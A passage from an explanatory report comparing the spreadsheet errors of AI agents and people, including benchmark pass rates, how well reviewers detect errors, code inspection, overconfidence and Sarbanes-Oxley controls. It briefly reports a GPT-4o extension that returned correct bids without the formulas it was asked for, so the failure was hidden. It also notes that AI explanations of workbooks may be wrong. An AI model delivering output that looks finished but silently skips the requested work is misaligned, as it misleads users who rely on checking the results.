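Scores on the test have also risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 16.9% of attempts, and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, passed 29.1%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In late November 2026, the *DAYJOB* page of Surge AI, which runs the test, still ranked the same 20 configurations, with Gemini 4 Argon first. Surge AI had added newer models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro to some of its other rankings but not to this one.

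### From failed tasks to wrong cells

Strict scoring compounds errors as a chain of formulas does, because a model must meet every criterion to pass. If a model has a 92% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria, and the chances are independent, it passes only 40% of the time. These failure rates are therefore not error rates, and they don't show that AI models are ten or twenty times worse than people.

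The effect is larger for workbooks. Apart from charts, a task in *SpreadsheetBench 2* counts as correct only if every cell that should change is right and no other cell has changed. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in the March 2026 ranking that Ma and colleagues publish, and it completed 34% of the financial modelling tasks, which require changes to more than a thousand cells on average. If the number were exactly 1,000 and errors were independent, a cell error rate of about 0.1% would be enough to produce that score. That error rate is lower than any human rate in the previous section.

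But most of those cells probably hold copied formulas. If the 1,000 cells came from 100 root formulas, the same score would imply an error rate of about 1.1% per root formula, which is ten times the per-cell rate and within the human range.

Errors also cluster within tasks. The agent described earlier that took its figures from the wrong rows got only about 4% of the cells right in that task. If every failed task had gone as badly, the cell error rate would be over 60%. Nobody can work out a cell error rate from the published score, because it is compatible with any rate from 0.1% to 60%.

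People would also fail most of these tests if researchers scored them the same way. At a 2% error rate per formula, a result that depends on 100 root formulas is wrong 87% of the time. Poeltl and colleagues did not test any people, so the best agent's 45% on the hard financial models may be better or worse than an unaided professional's score.

They explain that a human pass rate would depend on the modellers' experience, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. Researchers running spreadsheet experiments have faced the same choices since the 1980s, and they usually deal with them by reporting the conditions. Cost is a bigger obstacle, since the hardest task would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours.

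### The wall problem again

The closest available to a direct comparison between AI and people uses Panko and Sprague's problem about bidding to build a wall. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, gave a version with Welsh granite and prices in pounds to models from 2025 and earlier. Sixteen models got both bids right and four got them wrong, an error rate of 20%. (The text counts five wrong models, but the results table names only four.) The error rate was 24% for Panko's experienced MBA students and 35% for the undergraduates.

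All four wrong models produced bids that were too high, and each model's error was almost the same for both walls. This suggests the mistake was in something the two bids share, such as labour, rather than in the materials. Panko's participants often left out the crew size or the number of days, which would have made their bids too low.

The comparison favours the models in some ways. Thorne gave each model one attempt and scored only the final bid, while Panko looked for errors in the spreadsheets themselves. The models may also have seen the problem before. *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation* (2023), an early test of the wall problem on ChatGPT, assumed that the problem was unlikely to be in the training data, but it has been in print since the 1990s. Only three of the 17 models Thorne lists succeeded at a less familiar task, writing a single formula to sort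 and reformat a list of names. Excel rejected eight of the 14 failed formulas, so a user would at least have noticed those.

Grossman and colleagues asked their GPT-4o extension to build the original wall problem as a spreadsheet with formulas. It returned the right bids but no formulas, so checking the bids alone would have missed the failure. When they accepted its offer of a "dynamic" version, they got a spreadsheet with eight correct formulas, for which they would have congratulated a student. They then started again with only the text of the problem. The first result again had the right numbers and no formulas, but this time the dynamic version was a damaged file in which some formulas were right, some wrong and some missing. Because results can vary this much between attempts, one attempt per model is clearly not enough.

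A fair comparison would give people and current models the same written problems and the same chance to check and correct their work. Each model would need several runs. Experts who did not know who had built each workbook would count every error once, in the formula where it arose, and would check for missing items against a list they had drawn up in advance. No published study appears to have done all of this.

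The GDPval test meets some of these conditions. According to the research group Epoch AI, experts compare a model's work with a professional's on the same task, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. The tasks cover 44 occupations and include spreadsheets. But these preferences don't measure how many errors the work contains, and an expert may well prefer the tidier of two workbooks without noticing a wrong formula in it.

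### Slips, faulty reasoning and omissions

The kinds of error are easier to compare than the rates. The mechanical, logic and omission errors that people make all turn up in AI-made work:

| What the AI model did | Source | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| Took figures from the wrong rows | *SpreadsheetBench 2* | Mechanical |
| Added up a range that was one quarter off | *MBABench* | Mechanical |
| Altered one value when copying data | Grossman and Hsu | Mechanical |
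| Paid a full monthly salary twice a month | Poeltl and colleagues | Logic |
| Repaid debt only from cash and ignored an unused credit line | Poeltl and colleagues | Logic |
| Modelled 45 loan payments instead of 46 | Poeltl and colleagues | Omission |
| Left out three of nine leases | Garre and colleagues | Omission |
| Left out five of eight medical form codes | Garre and colleagues | Omission |

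AI may make a different mix of errors than people do. When Poeltl and colleagues sorted the inaccurate attempts by cause, they found that, besides the 44% with misread instructions, 28% lacked professional judgment and 2% lacked a basic plausibility check. If all three are logic errors, they make up 74% of the total, compared with about 45% in the two human experiments described earlier. Another 11% had mistakes in building the model, which could be of any type. The remaining 15% had technical failures, such as blank answer cells or formulas that showed #NAME?, which a user would probably notice.

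The 74% share of logic errors is a rough figure, because it counts attempts rather than individual errors and because a misread instruction can lead to an omission. If half of the misreadings led to omissions, the share would drop to 52%, not far from the human figure.

The stronger agents made far fewer technical errors than the weaker ones, but they misread instructions and misjudged the finance about as often. Among the eight weaker agents, which ran on Gemini, Grok, Kimi or Qwen models, errors in building or delivering the workbook accounted for 47% of the inaccurate attempts. Among the 12 stronger agents, which ran on Claude or GPT models, these errors accounted for only 13%, while misreading or poor judgment accounted for 85%. If a workbook pays everyone twice, its formulas can all work and refer to the right cells, so a reviewer has to go back to the instructions to find the error.

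## How many errors reviewers find

People who search a spreadsheet for errors typically find a little over half of them. Panko averaged the results of nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total, and got a detection rate of 60%. People are much better at avoiding errors, and get 95% to 99% of cells right when they write them. Proofreaders also miss many errors, catching 81% of simple spelling errors but only 66% of more complex ones.

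### Searching for planted errors

Most of these figures come from seeded-error experiments. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. The errors were simple and conspicuous, but participants found only about 55% of them. The accountants were better than the students at finding accounting errors. Participants who knew spreadsheets well worked faster than novices but found no more of the formula errors.

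*Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), a later experiment, tested whether the way a spreadsheet is presented affects how many errors people find. It asked 113 MBA students to find eight errors on a single page. People with a printout found about 55%, and people at a screen found about 45% but finished sooner. Some participants could see the formulas and others only the numbers, but this made no discernible difference. That result counts against the expectation that visible formulas make errors easy to catch. A formula helps only if the reviewer reads it and works out what it should have been, and on a one-page sheet many people may just have checked whether the numbers looked right.

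Reviewers did worst in a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko describe. Anderson planted 15 errors and recruited 65 people with an average of 6.8 years' spreadsheet experience. They found 37% of the errors, and nobody found them all. Anderson also ran 11 auditing programs on the same spreadsheet. Some of the results were:

| Planted error | Found by people | Found by programs |
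|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Sum includes extra cells | 57% | 9% |
| 25 typed instead of C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Error in a VLOOKUP formula | 6% | 9% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |
| Average of all 15 | 37% | 27% |

People found fewer than 40% of the cases for seven of the 15 errors. The average in any experiment of this kind depends on which errors are included, so the 60% is only a rough guide to how a reviewer would do on another spreadsheet.

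Professionals may do better than students. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, planted 42 errors in a small workbook of payroll and office expenses, adapted from an experiment by Howe and Simkin in which 228 students found 67% of the errors. Bishop and McDaid's participants also had to correct the errors. Thirteen professionals, mostly accountants, corrected 72%, and 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58%. Four of the errors were clerical, such as misspellings, and most of the professionals thought these irrelevant. Without those four, the professionals corrected 77% and the students 63%.

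The follow-up paper, *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis* (2008), reports that the difference between the professionals and the students was statistically significant. This seems to contradict the 1993 finding about formula errors. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the earlier participants may have rated their own expertise inaccurately. Extra time can't explain the professionals' advantage in the 2008 paper. They had no time limit, while the students had a single class period, but the professionals took less time on average, 28 minutes against 36.

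Experience did not help with every formula. One cell checked spending against a limit of 7,000, although a note on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected the error, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell exactly twice. Bishop and McDaid think the professionals may have understood the formula so easily that they didn't examine the number.

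Reviewers also sometimes notice an error but fail to fix it correctly. Another formula took its value from the wrong cell on a different sheet and then wrongly multiplied it by four. Thirty-eight percent of the professionals fixed it, while 46% noticed that something was wrong but changed it to another wrong formula. Most of the second group corrected the reference but left the multiplication in place.

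Bishop and McDaid's software recorded every cell that participants selected. The number of cells a person inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in the number of errors they corrected. This doesn't prove that inspecting more cells leads people to correct more errors, because careful people may do more of both, but a reviewer at a screen does have to select a cell to read its formula.

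Planted errors might be easier to find than real ones, because researchers tend to choose errors that are simple to describe. Aurigemma and Panko tested this with 44 spreadsheets that students had built from a written problem with known answers, a two-year income forecast for a company. The spreadsheets contained 97 errors. Students from a later run of the same course each checked one spreadsheet, without knowing whether it contained any errors. They found 54 of the 97, or 56%. This suggests that the planted errors in earlier experiments were, on average, probably not much easier to find than real ones.

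### Errors that leave no trace

The average combines two kinds of error that reviewers found at different rates. Aurigemma and Panko use "planning error" for a mistake someone makes before typing anything, such as choosing the wrong method, and "execution error" for a mistake in carrying out a sound plan. Reviewers found 69% of the execution errors but only 48% of the planning errors. A mistyped reference often looks odd beside the neighbouring cells, while a formula that correctly carries out the wrong idea may look normal.

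Omissions can be even harder to find. Powell and colleagues cite an experiment by Teo and Lee-Partridge in which students found mechanical errors most easily, followed by logic errors and then omissions. To notice an omission such as the shop's forgotten insurance payment, a reviewer has to work out what the shop pays for and then look for each item in the sheet.

Yet the error that Anderson's reviewers found most often was also an omission, a formula that left out a variable. They probably noticed it because the rest of the sheet showed what was missing. For example, if a cell labelled "total cost" adds up only materials and labour, and rent is in the row above, a reviewer can see that rent was left out, but nothing in the sheet would show this if rent weren't mentioned at all.

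The wall problem falls somewhere between these cases. *Hitting the Wall* (Panko, 1996) describes an early version of the experiment, in which students made 30 errors. They made 11 of these because they overlooked that each crew had two people. Three days multiplied by eight hours is a sensible formula for one worker's time, so the missing second worker isn't apparent from the formula. A reviewer needs the written problem to find the error, just as someone checking the AI-made table with three missing leases would need the original workbook.

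### What auditing software finds

Static analysis programs look for suspicious patterns, such as a formula that differs from its neighbours or a number stored as text. They did well in some early tests. Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a version of a real company spreadsheet and tried several programs on it. Scores ranged from 27% to 84%, although the person who judged most of the results had also planted the errors.

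Aurigemma and Panko got very different results with the students' natural errors. Five advanced students ran Excel's error checker and a program called Spreadsheet Professional on the same 44 spreadsheets. The researchers told them where the errors were and asked only whether the software had usefully flagged each one. With five students, two programs and 97 errors, there were 970 chances for a useful flag, and the students recorded five, about 0.5%.

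That percentage exaggerates how badly the software did. A program flags the same cells no matter who runs it, so counting five runs counts the same failures repeatedly. One student recorded all five flags, each for a different error. By that student's judgment, which was the most generous, the two programs together usefully flagged about 5% of the errors, while people found 56%.

The programs probably did so badly because 84% of these errors were planning errors. If someone applies the wrong tax rule in every row, the programs have no odd pattern to flag. But the test covered only the flagging functions. Spreadsheet Professional can also draw a map of where formulas have been copied, which makes a break in the pattern easy to see.

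Such maps revealed 43% of the errors that Powell's team found in its audit of 50 workbooks. The program's tests revealed 35%, and reading the remaining formulas revealed only 18%. This doesn't prove that software finds most errors in working spreadsheets, because the team used the software first and, as Aurigemma and Panko argued, may have missed many errors that only careful reading would reveal.

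### Code inspection

Programmers faced the same problem decades earlier. At IBM in the 1970s, Fagan developed code inspection, a method that assumes each reviewer will miss a lot. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, lists its seven steps:

1. **Planning.** The organiser prepares the materials, chooses the inspectors and schedules the meetings.
2. **Overview.** The team meets to learn what the program is for and how it works. Nobody hunts for errors yet.
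3. **Preparation.** Each inspector studies the code alone. Fagan meant this step only for understanding it, but many teams now find most of the errors here.
4. **Inspection meeting.** One person, the reader, explains the code in other words while the rest look for errors. A recorder writes them down, and the team leaves the solutions for later.
5. **Process improvement.** The team reports how long it took, how many errors it found and how serious they were, so that the organisation can improve its method.
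6. **Rework.** Someone corrects the errors.
7. **Follow-up.** Someone checks the corrections.

A moderator runs a code inspection, and the program's developer takes part as one of the inspectors. Most teams have three or four people, though some have as many as eight. They cover about 100 to 200 lines of code an hour and stop after an hour or two, because people find fewer errors when they hurry or get tired. A single inspection covers a few hundred lines at most, so large programs have to be inspected in pieces.

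The limit on speed comes from industry records. In one set that Panko cites, by Basili and Perricone, inspectors found 1.6 errors per hundred lines when they read 50 lines an hour, 1.2 at 150 lines an hour and 0.6 at 200. In another, by Russell, the figure fell from 3.7 at 150 lines an hour to 0.8 at 750. These figures don't show what share of the errors inspectors found, because nobody knew how many the code contained. Some of the slower teams may have been reading more complicated code with more errors to find, but the drop is large in both sets.

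Records on team size need similar caution. Weller found that teams of three discovered 1.8 errors per hundred lines and teams of four 2.8, or 56% more. A fourth inspector who is no better than the others can raise the total by at most a third through their own finds, so either the larger teams also worked differently or they had worse code to inspect.

According to Panko, a single inspector finds 20% to 40% of the errors in software, and a team typically finds 60% to 80%. The 2010 paper with Aurigemma gives 40% to 60% for one person. Software companies repeat the inspection at later stages and run other tests to catch more of the remaining errors.

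Inspecting spreadsheets this way looks practical for ordinary workbooks. At 100 to 200 formulas an hour, an inspector could read a typical workbook's unique formulas in two hours or less. One of the largest workbooks that Powell's team audited would take each inspector 8 to 17 hours, divided into many sessions. These estimates assume that a formula takes as long to check as a line of code. Panko wrote in 2016 that researchers still had to work out the right inspection speed for spreadsheets.

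### Why three reviewers miss the same errors

*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) is the main test of code inspection on a spreadsheet. Sixty students looked for eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Panko took steps to keep them from rushing. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. Those figures come from the paper's abstract; some of Panko's summaries give 67% and 92%. No group found an error that all three members had missed alone, and one group missed an error that a member had already found.

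If each of three reviewers has a 63% chance of finding an error, each has a 37% chance of missing it. If their chances are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.37³, or about 5%, so together they should find about 95%. Panko's groups found only 83% and missed 17%, more than three times the share expected if their chances were independent.

Two other sets of results show the same pattern. Bishop and McDaid merged the corrections of every possible group of three students from their experiment. Panko describes a software inspection experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono.

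| Experiment | One person | Three, if independent | Three, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, spreadsheet | 63% | 95% | 83% |
| Bishop and McDaid, spreadsheet | 58% | 93% | 81% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono, software | 23% | 54% | 44% |

Bishop and McDaid's students never met as groups, so badly run meetings can't explain their shortfall. The simplest explanation is that some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of a spreadsheet's errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 96% chance of finding any easy error and a 30% chance of finding any hard one. One reviewer then finds 63% of the errors on average. Three reviewers find nearly all the easy errors but only 66% of the hard ones, or 83% overall. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce both of Panko's figures without any reviewer influencing another.

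Anderson's results allow a similar calculation for errors that really did differ in difficulty. If all 15 errors had been equally hard to find, three independent reviewers who each found 37% would together have found about 75%. Using the actual rate for each error, the figure is about 66%. A second and third reviewer add little for errors that only 2% or 6% of people notice.

Panko asked whether the group meeting was necessary, since it only pooled what people had already found. Merging the three reviewers' lists would have worked just as well for finding errors, though a meeting may still be useful for deciding which items on the lists are real errors. Working in threes helped most with the errors that individuals found hardest to detect, so there is a stronger case for using several reviewers than for having them meet.

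Reviewers with different knowledge should miss fewer of the same errors. The accountants in the 1993 experiment found more accounting errors than the other participants, so a team might benefit more from adding an accountant than another spreadsheet expert. The US Army Corps of Engineers adopted this kind of mixed team for its planning models after legal opponents inspected some of the models and found errors. According to Aurigemma and Panko, subject experts and software professionals now inspect each new model together, which takes a few hundred hours.

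### What remains after a review

The compounding formula from earlier shows how much a review can help. Suppose 2% of cells are wrong and a result depends on 100 cells. Without a review, the chance of a wrong result is 87%. If a reviewer finds 60% of the errors and someone corrects them, 0.8% of cells are still wrong, and the chance of a wrong result is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 55%. If a team finds 83% and those are corrected, 0.34% of cells are still wrong, and the chance falls to 29%.

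| Share of errors found | 25 cells | 100 cells | 500 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 18% | 55% | 98% |
| 83% | 8% | 29% | 82% |

A single reviewer therefore removes most of the errors, but a result that depends on 100 cells is still more likely to be wrong than right. Reviewers would have to find about 97% of the errors to bring the chance of a wrong result down to 5%.

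A second team could help, but it would find a smaller share of errors than the first team, which would have removed the easy ones. With the invented split between easy and hard errors, a second team of three would find 66% of what was left, and the chance of a wrong result would fall from 29% to 11%. If it found 83%, as the first team did, the chance would fall to about 6%.

These calculations share the weaknesses of the original formula, which treats errors as independent and every error as important. They also assume that reviewers fix whatever they find and break nothing else. Bishop and McDaid's professionals often failed to fix errors they had found, and in the 1996 wall experiment, one student began the review with two errors and ended with three.

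### Do the rates apply to AI-made work?

People would also find about 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet made by an AI model if the errors were of similar kinds and the reviewer were in a similar position.

The best agents may make similar kinds of errors to people. Among the 12 stronger agents that Poeltl and colleagues tested, misread instructions and poor judgment accounted for 85% of the inaccurate attempts. In Aurigemma and Panko's student spreadsheets, planning errors made up 84% of all errors. The categories differ and one study counted attempts rather than errors, so the close match is partly luck. But both sets consist mostly of formulas that work but carry out the wrong idea, and reviewers found only 48% of the students' planning errors. AI-written formulas that rarely contain slips could be harder to review, because slips are the errors that people find most often.

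A reviewer checks someone else's work, which could be an advantage over checking one's own. After students had 20 minutes of instruction on finding errors, Panko gave them back their own models of the wall problem. Of the 19 students whose models were wrong, three (16%) fixed them completely and 12 changed nothing. The 16% is a share of models, but hardly any model had more than one error, so the share of errors fixed would be similar. The sample is tiny, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 40%. Even 40% is well below the share of errors people usually find in spreadsheets built by others.

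Another part of the gap arises because people correct many of their slips while they build a spreadsheet, leaving the errors they couldn't see. Planted errors have not gone through this correction. The students' models were also often badly laid out, with several quantities combined in one cell.

The slow-cooker spreadsheets are a better comparison, because their builders had also missed the errors in them. Other students then found 56% of those errors. The tasks were different, but a fresh reader probably sees errors that the builder can't. This is the best argument that people could check an AI model's work more effectively than their own.

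A reviewer who wrote the request to the AI model has another advantage, because they know what they meant. If an agent pays the staff a full monthly salary every two weeks, an employer who looks at the payroll total has a good chance of noticing. A stranger with only the written instructions might misread them the same way the agent did. The advantage disappears if the person forgot to mention something in the request, since neither the agent nor the reviewer will look for it.

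But someone who didn't build a spreadsheet has to work out how it fits together. In code inspection, the team uses its first meeting for this, and the developer takes part throughout. Panko cites a spreadsheet experiment by Joseph that confirmed this meeting helps, especially when the logic is complicated. A user can ask an AI model to explain a workbook it built, but the explanation may be wrong. The builder's knowledge also prevents false alarms. Powell's team dropped many issues after talking to the developers.

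The experiments also used small sheets full of errors, with eight on a page or 42 in a short workbook. An agent may produce a thousand cells with only a few wrong formulas, and a reviewer might read a hundred correct ones before reaching the first error. Since people find fewer errors as they speed up or get tired, reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of the errors in a workbook of that size than in a one-page exercise.

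A reasonable guess is that a lone reviewer who understands the task and reads every formula will find about half the errors in a small AI-made workbook with visible formulas. The guess doesn't cover values that a model supplied directly. In the 1996 experiment, participants who saw only numbers did as well as the others, but a reviewer can judge a total by adding up the column above it. The labels on the shop's receipts have no comparable check.

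Measuring the rate directly would require giving people AI-made work with a known set of errors and counting how many they find. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) instead examined how people check, by observing analysts at a large software company as they reviewed analyses an AI assistant had produced. Some analysts worked mainly from the data and others mainly from the procedure the assistant had followed, which in a spreadsheet would mean reading the formulas. The researchers also recorded noticing a possible problem separately from confirming that it was an error.

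## Overconfidence and the checks people skip

A reviewer who reads every formula finds a little over half of the errors, but most spreadsheets never get that kind of review. One likely reason is overconfidence, which means that people think the spreadsheets they build are more accurate than they are.

### How wide the gap is

In Brown and Gould's early experiment, all nine experienced developers made at least one error, yet on average they rated themselves "quite confident", a four on a five-point scale. This rating is hard to interpret because it is unclear what error rate a four represents. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) used a percentage instead. Eighty students built a two-year forecast for a slow-cooker company, alone or in groups of three, and then estimated the percentage chance that their spreadsheet contained an error.

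| | Average estimate | Spreadsheets with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 35 students working alone | 18% | 86% |
| 45 students in groups of three | 13% | 27% |

If the people who worked alone had estimated correctly, about six of their 35 spreadsheets would have had errors, but 30 did. The students who worked in groups made much more accurate estimates only because their spreadsheets were better, since they were slightly more confident than the people who worked alone.

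People can remain overconfident even after they see the results. Panko showed one class the figures and asked who thought they were among the 14% who had made no error. Well over half raised their hands.

Overconfidence seems to come partly from bad arithmetic. In a second experiment, students put the chance of an error in a single cell at 12.5% on average, about three times the usual rate in experiments. At that rate, the compounding formula gives a 25-cell spreadsheet a 96% chance of containing an error. But the same students underestimated the chance of an error in a whole spreadsheet, putting it at well under half.

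Panko cites an experiment by Reithel and colleagues in which people trusted a long, well-formatted spreadsheet more than a short or untidy one, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for errors. AI agents can quickly produce long, tidy workbooks, so this bias could easily be a bigger problem with their work.

### Does a warning help?

The second experiment tested whether a warning would reduce overconfidence. Fifty-five students each built two spreadsheets, the wall bid and a harder version of the slow-cooker forecast. About half first read, in bold type, that 40% of earlier students had got the wall bid wrong and 80% the forecast.

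| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of an error, before building | 37% | 56% |
| Expected chance of an error, after building | 31% | 43% |
| Forecasts wrong | 85% | 68% |
| Walls wrong | 52% | 46% |
| Students with both spreadsheets right | 7% | 25% |

Panko emphasises the last row, where the share more than triples, but only from two students out of 27 to seven out of 28. The difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that a warning could do harm. A two-sided test gives a probability of about 7.5% that a difference this large would arise by chance. Neither task showed a significant improvement by itself. The warning probably helped, but the evidence is weak.

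The effect on overconfidence looks larger. Averaged over the two tasks, the unwarned students' spreadsheets were wrong 69% of the time, nearly 40 percentage points more than they expected after building them. For the warned students the gap was 14 points, because they expected more errors and also made fewer. (Panko compares the estimates with the 93% of unwarned students who got at least one of the two spreadsheets wrong. This exaggerates the gap, since each estimate was for one spreadsheet.)

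Even so, two thirds of the warned students' forecasts were wrong. The experiment also couldn't show whether the students would check their work more thoroughly in future, which might matter more than building it more carefully. Microsoft's advice to verify whatever Copilot creates is a weaker warning than the one these students read, because it gives no error rate.

### Why confidence survives

Panko's explanation is that people notice the errors they fix but get no signal from the ones that remain. Someone who catches three of five mistakes while building a budget feels good at spotting errors, because they remember the three and nothing on the screen shows the other two.

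The warning experiment fits this account. Across both groups, the students' estimate of their chance of making an error fell from 49% before building to 38% afterwards. But nobody counted how many errors they corrected while building, so they might also have lowered their estimates out of relief that the task was easier than it looked.

Research on other kinds of work has also found overconfidence. In a ship-handling simulation that Panko describes, experienced officers repeatedly steered too close to other vessels and became more confident each time they avoided a collision. Experience alone doesn't correct overconfidence. Expert bridge players judge their chances well because they see the result of each hand and analyse it. Blackjack dealers also see many hands, but they have no reason to study them and judge the odds no better than anyone else. Most spreadsheet builders are like the dealers,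 since they can work for decades without learning how many of their formulas were wrong.

Organisations can get stuck in the same way. Panko and Ordway (2008), in *Sarbanes-Oxley*, describe a vicious cycle in which companies that don't test their spreadsheets never learn how many errors they have, so they see no need to test. Companies may not learn about the errors from bad results either. Hicks's inspection at NYNEX found an error that would have been worth several hundred million dollars but was too small a share of the total to look odd. A company that overpays for an acquisition because of a spreadsheet error can easily blame the market.

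People may also think they have tested a spreadsheet when they have only looked at it. In an unpublished study that Panko mentions, developers said they didn't see how an error was possible after spending "so much time" testing. When asked whether testing had taken 20% to 40% of their time, they typically said that would be crazy. In a set of 84 software projects, testing took 27% to 34% of total resources, and the people involved in every project said that was too little.

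### What organisations check

The older surveys found little formal checking. In Hall's 1996 survey, another developer had checked 17% of the spreadsheets. In a 1992 survey by Galletta and Hufnagel, 15% of firms required an audit after development, and people fully followed the rules or guidelines on such audits only 10% of the time.

If colleagues check 17% of spreadsheets and find 60% of the errors in them, they catch about 10% of all errors, assuming the checked spreadsheets have as many errors on average as the rest. The detection rates in the previous section show what a review can do, but most errors are in spreadsheets that no colleague reviews.

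Baker, Powell and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users*, point out that Hall collected these figures in Australia in late 1991, and that only 82 people answered the questions about controls. Their own survey had 1,597 respondents, of whom 24% said they always tested their spreadsheets and 17% said they never did. Most respondents were business-school graduates or on the mailing lists of companies that sell modelling software, so they were probably more careful than average.

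Surveys of ordinary offices found less testing. *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use* (2019) covered finance and registry staff at a higher education institution. Of the 37 who answered, 59% never tested the spreadsheets they created and 11% always did. In *Exploring Spreadsheet Use and Practices in a Technologically Constrained Setting* (2022), a survey of one organisation, 58% never tested and 24% rarely did. Among the few who tested, 77% said they used common sense and 40% checked cells with a calculator. Because the surveys covered very different groups, these results don't show that people test less than they did in 2008.

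"Testing" can also refer to very different practices. *Spreadsheets and Sarbanes-Oxley* (Panko, 2006) reports a poll, taken during a 2005 webcast, that asked 861 finance professionals how their firms tested spreadsheets that mattered for financial reporting. Only 12% said their firm tested every cell, and 2% said it tested every cell with more than one tester. Code inspection, the method with the best evidence behind it, requires more than one tester to check every cell.

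Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts for *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*. Of these, 96% used a "sniff test", a quick look at whether the final figures seemed reasonable. Someone other than the developer reviewed spreadsheets in 73% of cases, but only 13% used test cases and 7% used auditing software.

At least eight of the people interviewed described important spreadsheets that got less review than usual because an executive had done the analysis alone, few people were allowed to see it, or the decision couldn't wait. One senior analyst called checking someone else's cells "a very tedious process", and another person said that people examined formulas in depth only when they had a reason to. People who are overconfident about a spreadsheet rarely see a reason to check it that closely.

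These figures are all self-reported. People surveyed about good practice are more likely to exaggerate their checking than to understate it, so the true rates are probably lower.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act gave companies a strong reason to check the spreadsheets behind their financial reports. *Beyond Regulatory Compliance for Spreadsheet Controls* (Leon, Abraham and Kalbers, 2010) summarises the two most relevant sections. Section 302 makes a public company's top executives responsible for its internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch misstatements, and requires them to report on those controls every quarter. Section 404 requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and an outside auditor to examine them as well.

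These duties cover spreadsheets that feed into the financial reports, but the law doesn't set a maximum error rate or require anyone to read every formula. A company fails if it has even one "material weakness", meaning a reasonable possibility that its controls will miss a misstatement large enough to matter to investors. According to Panko, the research firm Glass, Lewis & Company studied 899 such cases and found that share prices fell by an average of 4% right after the announcement.

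Even with that incentive, many companies did little about spreadsheets in particular. Coster, Leon and colleagues surveyed 38 US public companies for *Controls over Spreadsheets for Financial Reporting in Practice* (2011), though not all answered every question. Of the 24 that said whether they had a policy specifically for spreadsheets, 21 had none. More than half had a formal review process, but only 23% had an independent review group. Seven of 23 said their reviewers had little or no experience with the spreadsheet's subject. Such reviewers could probably spot a broken reference but would have trouble recognising a formula that applies the wrong accounting rule.

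The available figures don't show whether the law reduced errors, because they count material weaknesses in companies' controls, not errors. Leon and colleagues report that 77 companies disclosed material weaknesses caused by poor spreadsheet controls between 2004 and mid-2008, in 113 annual reports. Jaeger, in *2007 material weaknesses plummet*, found only 14 material weaknesses of any kind among more than 400 large companies, compared with nearly 900 in a similar study from 2006. Jaeger credits Section 404 with a dramatic improvement.

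Some of that improvement may be real, but the two counts may not have covered the same companies. Between the counts, after complaints about cost, regulators also changed the rules to let companies and auditors concentrate on the most important controls. In addition, a material weakness is a gap in a company's safeguards, which may or may not have let a wrong number through.

Coster and colleagues asked companies whether internal reviews had documented errors in financial statements caused by spreadsheets, and five of 24 said yes. This is the closest thing to a count of errors, but it can't show a change because there is no comparable figure from before 2002. Nobody seems to have audited similar spreadsheets before and after the law, so its effect on their error rates is unknown.

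### Confidence in AI

When an AI model does the work, users have to judge its accuracy as well as their own. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

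The second result need not contradict Panko's, because the two studies measured different kinds of confidence. Panko's students were confident in a finished spreadsheet, so they had little reason to check it. The workers in the survey were confident that they could do the task themselves, which gives a person something to compare the AI's answer with.

The survey also relies on self-reports, and it shows only a correlation between confidence and critical thinking. Some people may have sensibly trusted the AI and thought less about its answers because the task was easy and the AI was good at it.

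In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) worry that as AI becomes reliable enough to take on more spreadsheet work, people will lose the habit of thinking critically about the problem and its solution. They argue that this is a greater risk than wrong answers. They don't measure the effect, but simple arithmetic shows how better AI could leave more errors behind. In the previous section's example, a review cut the share of wrong cells from 2% to 0.8%. If a better model gets only 1% wrong but the user stops checking, the full 1% remains, which is more than the 0.8% left after the review.

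Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. They had 246 people use AI to answer 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. This is stronger evidence than a survey because the researchers could compare each estimate with a real score. However, the study used logic puzzles, and checking a workbook may be different.

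### A human check as a legal safeguard

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness. Most AI work in spreadsheets falls outside this group, but an employer who used AI to score applicants in a worksheet might well be covered.

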